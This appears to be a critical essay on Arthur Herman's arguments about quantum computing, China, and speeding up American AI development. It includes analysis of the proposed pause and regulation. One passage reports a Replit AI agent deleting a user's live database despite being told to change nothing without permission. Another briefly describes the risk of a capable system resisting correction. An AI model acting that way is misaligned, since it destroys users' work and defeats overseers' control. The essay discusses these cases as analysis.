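Herman wrote in 2017 that most experts thought a code-breaking machine might be only a decade away. He treated fifty qubits as the threshold of "quantum supremacy", the point where a quantum computer beats every ordinary one at some task. Google announced in 2019 that its 53-qubit machine had done in 200 seconds what would take a supercomputer 10,000 years, and IBM replied that its supercomputer could do it in two and a half days. In *Getting America Quantum Ready In 2020*, Herman correctly calculated that Google's machine needed a thousandth of IBM's time, but his figure of "1 ½ trillionth" of 10,000 years is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

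Code-breaking remained distant after quantum computers passed fifty qubits, because qubits make errors and Shor's method needs long, reliable calculations. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one more dependable "logical" qubit. In 2024, by Aaronson's account, Google used about a hundred physical qubits to make a logical qubit that lasted roughly twice as long as the physical ones. The Hoover Institution's guide *The Quantum Revolution* (2026) cites an estimate that breaking standard encryption would take at least 100,000 qubits, and confirms that no such machine exists. It suggests that, on aggressive assumptions, machines that can correct their own errors might appear in the early 2030s, though modestly slower progress on any one component could delay them by many years.

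Herman's decade ends in 2027, so he was probably too early, but perhaps not by much. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, written after a conference at the end of 2025, Aaronson said that the year's experiments had made him take company targets for 2028 or 2029 more seriously. Herman was also right to dismiss the sceptics who called large quantum computers mathematically impossible, since experiments have steadily weakened their case. By July 2026, in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Aaronson considered it clear that existing machines beat ordinary computers at certain specialised tasks, although reliable large-scale machines remained the real goal.

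Governments do not have to wait for that date to protect themselves. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, a quantum computer could not solve quickly either. In 2018 Herman doubted that many of these systems would work as well for sensitive financial data. He preferred quantum key distribution, in which two parties share an encryption key by sending quantum signals. An eavesdropper has to measure the signals, which disturbs them and reveals the spying. But the method distributes only the key, and Herman acknowledged that without repeaters, which no one had yet invented, it worked over no more than about 200 kilometres. Post-quantum standards now exist, and organizations can implement them on their existing networks. The American government aims to finish its switch by 2035, at an estimated cost of $7 billion.

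This defence weakens the comparison with the atomic bomb. A country that builds the first code-breaking computer can read other people's messages, but its own remain exposed until it changes its encryption, which it can do whether or not it wins the race. New encryption does not protect data that spies have already copied, because they can store it and decrypt it years later. That is a reason to replace the encryption quickly, a task Herman called at least as important as building the computer.

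### Chinese spending

In the *American Affairs* essay, Herman wrote that China was outspending the federal government "thirtyfold", but his own figures give a ratio of about 23 to 1. He cited a budget of $11.4 billion over two and a half years for a new quantum laboratory at Hefei, or about $4.6 billion a year, against American spending of roughly $200 million a year. In a 2019 column, *The Quantum Revolution Is Coming, Ready Or Not*, he put the ratio at more than 20 to 1. Three years later, in Forbes' *Waging War on Quantum*, he put it at four to one without explaining the change. Higher American spending after 2018 may account for some of the drop.

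Even the 23-to-1 ratio is a poor measure of who was ahead, because it compares one Chinese laboratory's announced budget with what Washington was already spending on research. It also leaves out Google, IBM, Microsoft and Intel, which Herman agreed were leading the world in quantum computing. He conceded in the 2019 column that "money isn't everything".

His case is better for quantum communication. China launched the first quantum communications satellite in 2016 (the *Wall Street Journal* article puts the launch a year too late) and built a 2,000-kilometre network between Beijing and Shanghai. The Hoover guide still puts China ahead in communication in 2026, and the United States ahead in computing. It describes a close contest between the United States, China and Europe in quantum sensors, which measure gravity, time and magnetic fields very precisely. A single ratio for total spending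 does not show these differences between fields.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

The Manhattan Project is a strange model for Herman, given his argument in *Freedom's Forge*. The Army ran the project, chose the sites and owned the plants, and the government was the only customer. Herman nonetheless gives business the leading role in quantum technology. He and Friedson wrote that the private sector has "the most essential role to play", while the government should help set priorities, standards and goals. In *America Needs an Industrial Policy* (2019), he described the government's job as "oversight, not oversteering", and borrowed Knudsen's phrase about keeping all noses pointed in the same direction.

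The two models are more alike than they sound, because in both, private companies ran government-owned plants. Companies such as DuPont built and operated plants for the Manhattan Project, and other firms ran the factories of the Defense Plant Corporation. In 2019 Herman listed that corporation among the tools a modern industrial policy might use, so he is less hostile to public ownership than his praise of private enterprise suggests.

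Herman argued that the market would not do everything on its own. American companies were building quantum computers but, apart from Google, showed little interest in defending against them. He blamed this partly on training, since physicists build the machines while mathematicians and computer scientists work on encryption. Federal research money went to at least seven agencies with no common plan. He proposed a National Quantum Security Council to set objectives and timetables, with leaders from the federal standards institute and the military's cyber command.

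For quantum research, Herman cited a proposal to spend $500 million over five years, a sixtieth of the $30 billion in today's dollars that he said the Manhattan Project cost. The wartime government also bought everything the factories made. Quantum companies have no such customer and, according to the Hoover guide, may never find a commercial market large enough to repay their investors. If they don't, a programme modelled on *Freedom's Forge* would need Washington to buy quantum computers as well as pay for research.

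Wilson had suggested that the mobilization held lessons for climate change and health care. In his review, Duncan also objected that the war economy had a single aim, to produce weapons in great quantity, while a peacetime economy has many conflicting ones. Herman's proposal is narrower than Wilson's, but the objection applies to it too, because the purpose of a bomber was clear in 1942, whereas researchers are still looking for profitable uses of quantum computers.

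The other half of Herman's plan was a formal alliance whose members would share more with each other and less with China. He found that American scientists worked with colleagues in Canada, Australia and Britain, but that their governments hardly cooperated and export controls made researchers afraid to share results. The Hoover guide also supports an alliance, but rejects Herman's idea of a race. No country can build the technology alone, since Finland makes some of the best refrigerators for quantum processors and Japan supplies many of the lasers. The guide predicts that any breakthrough will become global knowledge within months, which would make being first worth much less than Herman claimed.

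### The Quantum Alliance Initiative and the 2018 Act

Herman pursued the plan through his Quantum Alliance Initiative at Hudson. In 2019 it published a guide for business executives and gathered companies, laboratories and universities from eight countries to draft standards for quantum key distribution and quantum random-number generators. The group submitted its drafts to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets global communications standards. Later reports estimated the damage a quantum attack could do to the power grid and the financial system.

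It is not clear who paid for the Initiative, but companies with an interest in its work took part. Quantum eMotion, which develops quantum random number generators, announced that it had joined the Hudson Institute programme. A co-founder of IonQ sat on the advisory board, as Herman disclosed in 2022 when he defended the company against a short seller, an investor betting that its shares would fall. Herman had seen IonQ's computer running and could fairly say that it was not a hoax, but that did not settle whether the company described its prospects honestly. Aaronson later accused IonQ of "wild misrepresentations" to governments about what quantum computers would be good for.

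Herman has made large claims about his role in the debate. He and Friedson wrote in 2018 that the October conference had brought together experts in quantum computing and in defences against it "perhaps for the first time". Hudson Institute's *What's Next for Quantum in 2021* later described the conference as "the very first conference on quantum technology in Washington".

Herman gave an existing campaign publicity and a memorable comparison, but judging by the order of events, he deserves little credit for the law that followed. He wrote "Call it the National Quantum Initiative" in the *Wall Street Journal* as if he were naming something new, though the same article reports that Congress had already held hearings on a national initiative, on 24 October, and that the $500 million proposal came from the National Photonics Initiative, an alliance of scientific societies and companies that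 work with light.

President Trump signed the National Quantum Initiative Act in December 2018. It authorised about $1.25 billion over five years for research through the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That was two and a half times what the photonics group had requested, though Herman complained in 2019 that it was only a fraction of Chinese spending. By December 2024, when he hosted Hudson Institute's *Reauthorizing the National Quantum Initiative*, the five years had run out and Congress had not yet approved the bill to renew the programme.

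## His argument for speeding up American AI

Herman set out his views on AI in three magazine articles. He wrote *Don't Let China Determine the Future of Artificial Intelligence* for National Review in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and a Chinese spy balloon had just crossed the United States. He published *How to Win the AI War* in Tablet later that year, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate to regulate the AI industry. In 2024 he wrote a longer article about China for Commentary, and Hudson Institute republished it.

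Herman argues that AI finds patterns in data and can never truly think, so the fear that machines will take over is a fantasy. AI makes predictions, and people still decide what to do with them. He says China has a state plan for the technology and will not pause to debate its ethics, so an American moratorium or strict regulation would help China and give the U.S. government more power over its citizens. He wants a national strategy that frees private companies to go faster.

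He mistakenly calls Altman's company "OpenSource AI" and describes ChatGPT as open-source, although OpenAI keeps the model behind it private. His argument does not depend on these careless errors.

### Can machine learning become thinking?

Machine learning means building AI systems by fitting models to data instead of writing out every rule. To make a spam filter, for example, programmers collect thousands of messages that people have sorted into spam and ordinary mail. Software converts each message into numbers, and the model predicts which kind it is. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. After enough rounds, the model can sort new messages. The model behind ChatGPT was first trained in much the same way, by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text.

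Herman describes this process fairly well in Tablet. If A and B have gone together in the past, the model predicts that they will again, and more data makes it more accurate. He then draws a much stronger conclusion from Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Larson argued that intelligence requires understanding what causes what, and that a machine cannot get this understanding from associations in data. Herman writes that a program may fool a human observer, but that its "inferiority to that observer in thinking, imagining, or creating, remains permanent".

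One of Herman's examples counts against this. His *Commentary* article gives a dramatic account of May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game go. Five months later DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had no past human patterns to copy because its programmers had given it only the rules and no human games. It started with random moves, played millions of games against itself and came to favour the moves that won. It then played 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Korean master Lee Sedol, and won them all.

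Go is a closed game, but AI has since produced new results in mathematics. FunSearch, another DeepMind system, provided an early example in December 2023. The problem was to pick as many points as possible from a grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three were in a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest set mathematicians had found contained 496. FunSearch found a set of 512. It used a language model to write short programs that build such sets. A second program scored the results, and the model then worked from the best programs to write better ones.

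This is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines will always be inferior at creating. A defender of Larson could reply that a set of points is not knowledge of causes in the physical world, or that the language model does not understand what it found. That may be true, but then we can no longer infer what machines will be unable to do from their lack of understanding. Herman relies on that inference to dismiss the danger.

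The usual argument for that danger is that engineers could give a very capable system a goal that leaves out something people care about, and the system might pursue that goal and resist correction. It would not have to be conscious or hate people. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but the nature of machine learning does not rule it out. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center raises the same alarm about China as Herman does, but also warns that machines far more intelligent than humans would pose "special, perhaps even unique risks".

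Herman obscures the question by defining artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a scenario in which AI becomes so powerful that it decides to replace humanity. AGI normally means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, whether or not it threatens them. People who use the normal definition can expect AGI and still disagree about whether it will be safe, but under Herman's, anyone who rejects the scenario of the Terminator films must also reject AGI. His definition is also hard to reconcile with the race he wants America to win. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a Washington strategy in which AGI is the prize.

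### Who makes the decisions?

Herman bases his claim that people will stay in charge on *Power and Prediction* (2022), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They argue that AI separates prediction from judgement. If a bank's model estimates an 8 per cent chance that a payment is fraudulent, someone still has to decide whether the risk justifies blocking it and possibly annoying an honest customer. Herman thinks that cheap, accurate predictions will let the people closest to a problem make more of these decisions themselves.

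He applies this to jobs, where he expects AI to take over the tedious tasks and leave people with more responsibility. He complains that gloomy forecasts leave out the jobs AI will create, citing Goldman Sachs's figure of 300 million lost jobs and the World Economic Forum's figure of 85 million. But the Forum's report also predicted 97 million new jobs, which supports his case. Herman presents Goldman's figure as jobs that AI could replace in the United States and Europe, but it was a worldwide estimate of work exposed to automation. His own evidence is a University of Warwick study that found more jobs created than lost. The study predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about systems that can write reports or software.

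The separation of prediction from judgement describes the bank well, but not AI agents, which receive a goal and carry out many steps on their own. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database without any person having decided that it should.

Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones. People could still step in, as Herman would point out, but only after the event. Whether a person makes each decision depends on how much freedom the operators give the system, and they have a commercial reason to give it more, since an agent that needs frequent approval saves less work.

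Herman's own account of China also shows that AI does not by its nature leave judgement to people. According to the *Commentary* article, Chinese judges must follow the advice of a court AI system or explain in writing why they did not. He also expects the Chinese military to hand more decisions to AI as its confidence grows, even in its nuclear missile force. He put the point better in *National Review*, writing that the future of AI depends on whether we want to be free individuals or "passive cogs in someone else's machine". On this view, human control is something people have to protect.

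### China's plan

Herman compares the Chinese reaction to AlphaGo with America's reaction to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. More than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol in 2016, and the government banned live coverage of its match against Ke Jie to avoid a national humiliation. Less than two months after that match, the government released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to lead the world by 2030.

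In all three articles, Herman says President Xi Jinping set aside about $150 billion to make China the first "AI-driven" nation. The 2017 plan calls for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, about $150 billion at the exchange rate of the time, but it contains no budget of that size. Herman, or whoever he took the figure from, seems to have turned a target for the industry's size into government spending.

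Another of his figures is implausible. He writes that Chinese spending on generative AI will reach about $13 billion by 2027, a third of the world's AI investment. Later in the same article he says that Chinese start-ups attracted $17 billion in 2021, nearly a fifth of the world's private AI investment. Both could be true only if worldwide investment fell by more than half between 2021 and 2027. One third is probably generative AI's share of China's own AI spending.

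Herman's argument is much stronger when he writes about surveillance in Xinjiang, the home of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people. The authorities put 160,000 cameras in the regional capital and set up thousands of checkpoints with face and iris scanners. Human Rights Watch took apart a police app and found that it flagged people who had spent time abroad, had certain content on their phones or used a lot of electricity, and alerted the police so that officers could investigate them. AI helps a government control a population there, and Herman is right that the American debate about students cheating on essays looks trivial by comparison.

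He weakens the case by overstating other parts of it. He describes China's social credit system as scoring ordinary people on how faithfully they follow the rules, but China has no single national score for its citizens. The system consists largely of blacklists, many of them for companies or people who ignore court orders to pay debts. He also says that any AI private companies develop automatically belongs to the army. Chinese law does require companies to help the intelligence services, and the state pushes civilian and military researchers to work together, but neither gives the army automatic ownership. His most speculative argument uses Chinese officers' writings on biotechnology to raise the possibility of weapons aimed at a particular race.

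Faster AI development in the United States would do little for the Uighurs, because the cameras, checkpoints and databases used to watch them already exist. It might matter more outside China. Herman cites David Yang, a Harvard economist who found that China exports large amounts of AI technology and warned that this could help to spread autocracy. American companies could compete for some of those customers, though a government that wants to watch its opponents may prefer a supplier that doesn't ask how its technology will be used.

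In National Review, Herman argues that data is decisive because AI models improve as they take in more of it. He therefore treats the Chinese spy balloon, Huawei's 5G networks and Chinese-made cranes in American ports as ways to gather data for China's AI. Each may be a security problem, but data is useful only for related tasks. Shipping container records, for example, can help someone track military cargo but will not help train a model to write software.

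### The call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, called in an open letter for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning whom Herman had quoted on its limits. They wanted laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check, while other AI research continued. They also wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause.

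The historian Niall Ferguson, in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, explained the signers' reasoning by comparing AI with nuclear and biological weapons, whose potential for catastrophe was clear very early. The signers believed that building superhuman AI without international rules could also end in catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected disaster, doubted that anyone could devise such rules in six months, and Ferguson thought Yudkowsky was almost certainly right.

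Herman replies that the pause would bind only the side that kept its word, and that China would benefit because it would keep developing AI. He cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had published serious fears about AI with Henry Kissinger but still opposed the six-month pause because he thought it would benefit China. Herman's argument has some historical support, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them.

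This is a good answer to a pause by America alone, but the letter asked for a pause that others could verify. Herman doesn't consider whether inspectors could detect large training runs, which need many thousands of specialised chips, or whether Beijing might have its own reasons to agree. He does report that Chinese military writers worry that AI in nuclear decision-making could bring on a confrontation too quickly for people to think or stop it, which is one such reason. That danger gets worse if both countries speed up, and it does not come from a machine deciding to replace humanity. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other but agreed on nuclear limits because both feared the same accident.

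Others reject the idea of a race that one country can win. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the American government for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve lasting dominance. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but thinks that maximum acceleration, combined with denying China chips, could produce results far worse than the threat. Herman compares AI to electricity. His case is stronger if the comparison holds, because a country that adopts AI widely and early gains even if its rival does too. But the comparison also suggests that a six-month delay would not decide the future of freedom, since electricity had no finish line.

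### Regulation and the national strategy

Herman's suspicion of regulation begins with Altman. He argues in Tablet that a company that volunteers for regulation can shape the rules in its own favour, and that officials are happy to go along because fear of AI gives them a reason to control the industry. This is one of his better points, since Altman had proposed that the government license the most powerful models, and an established company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up cannot. But Altman also told the senators that too much regulation might slow American industry and let China get ahead, so his position was closer to Herman's than the article suggests.

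The argument is less convincing when Herman says that regulation would lead America down the Chinese path. He treats mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, rules about which opinions a chatbot may express, and police databases as steps in the same direction, though they are very different. He objects that President Biden's order on government AI served an ideology of diversity, and he sees official efforts against misinformation as a pretext for limiting speech. Those objections concern political content and do not address the case for safety tests.

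His claims about state control are also in tension. He expects it to stifle innovation in America, but he says centralised control is what makes the threat from China so great. If control slows down innovators, it should slow down China's as well. Chinese regulators do restrict AI. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to keep their output in line with "core socialist values". This weakens a reply he could make, that the two governments want different things and that Beijing pays for AI while American regulators would only restrict it.

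Herman writes in both *Tablet* and *Commentary* that there are "unknown risks with AI, as with any disruptive technology", and in *Tablet* he adds that the results can startle the people who built the system. He thinks a hostile actor could use deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of people, to disrupt an election or confuse the public in a crisis. He proposes speeding up AI so that companies can build better ways to detect fakes. Detection helps, but the same progress also improves the fakes, and he does not explain why detection would stay ahead.

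His national AI strategy is less detailed than his quantum plan. He wants the government to support research and use technology that private companies have already developed, instead of ordering models to its own specifications. He points to graphics processors, which train models much faster than ordinary chips, and to chips that engineers can reprogram for special tasks. He also wants companies to help the military willingly, and regrets that Google withdrew from a Pentagon project after its employees protested. He describes the project as facial recognition for finding terrorists, but its main purpose was to identify objects in drone footage. In 2024 he still wrote that Americans did not know where they were going with AI or how to get there.

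Federal policy has since moved in Herman's direction. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, recount that President Trump rescinded Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information, and that the White House later issued an action plan titled "Winning the Race". They think the race is not worth running. Herman had warned in 2023 that regulators would hold the industry back, but Ferguson (2026) found almost no regulation. Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, constrained only by money and physical limits.

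### *Founder's Fire* and the AI builders

Herman's detailed statements on AI date from 2023 and 2024. He returned to the subject more briefly in *The Golem in the Machine*, a review of Michael Rosen's *Like Silicon from Clay*, which uses figures from Jewish folklore to explore AI. These include the golem, a clay servant that obeys its maker, and the dybbuk, a harmful spirit that possesses people. Herman complained that Rosen had neglected China, and suggested casting China as the dybbuk and the American AI industry as the golem that waits for orders to protect. He also asked why Rosen had left out mainstream Jewish and Christian moral teaching. This was a change of emphasis from 2023, when he had accused Americans of dithering over the "ethics" of AI, though he still pictured AI as a servant with no will of its own.

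*Founder's Fire* (2026) is a history of America from 1776 to Trump whose latest heroes include the builders of AI. Herman argues that people who create companies and people who create or remake political institutions share the virtues of vision, willingness to take risks and ability to learn from failure. George Washington adapted after repeated defeats in battle, much as Henry Ford adapted after failures in business. Herman made part of this argument earlier in *Trump and Musk Share the Founder’s Mindset* (2025), where he contrasted the two men with presidents who had merely managed the government.

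In *Founders' Fire*, Herman casts managers as villains who take over what founders have built and replace vision with charts and bureaucracy. In an interview with the historian Victor Davis Hanson, he described a cycle in which the founders' energy hardens into institutions until a crisis such as the Civil War brings renewal. This resembles the old declinist contrast between vitality and routine, except that in Herman's version the vitality returns.

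Olsen (2026), in *America's Vision Statement*, admired the book and drew out its political conclusion, that America should back Trump and Trump should back the AI revolution. But he noticed that Herman says very little about any president between Lincoln and Trump. Franklin Roosevelt was as bold a political founder as any, and he used his boldness to restrain business. Ronald Reagan, another bold founder, promoted the free trade that encouraged managers to move factories abroad, though Herman blames the managers for the move. Both men had the founder's virtues, but neither followed the policies Herman thinks founders should support. Olsen also thought that a democracy should encourage the argument over AI and jobs, because Americans of nearly all political views believe the public interest sometimes has to limit private power.

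The political scientist Jeffrey Polet was much harsher in *American Prometheus*, published by Religion & Liberty Online. He accused Herman of counting the benefits of new technology and ignoring the harms, even in the chapter on the atomic bomb. He also found Herman's use of the word "founder" too loose to be useful. At one point Herman defines a founder as someone who sees a problem and works to solve it at some personal risk, which would include a great many people. Herman even praises Robert McNamara as a founder, though McNamara became famous for managing Ford and then the Pentagon by statistics, which Herman condemns in managers.

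The looseness of Herman's theory matters for AI because AI's founders disagree. Musk, who shares a chapter title with Trump, signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Altman, who helped found OpenAI, asked the Senate to regulate AI. The theory gives a reason to admire both men's daring, but a government cannot use it to decide how to respond when they ask to be slowed down.
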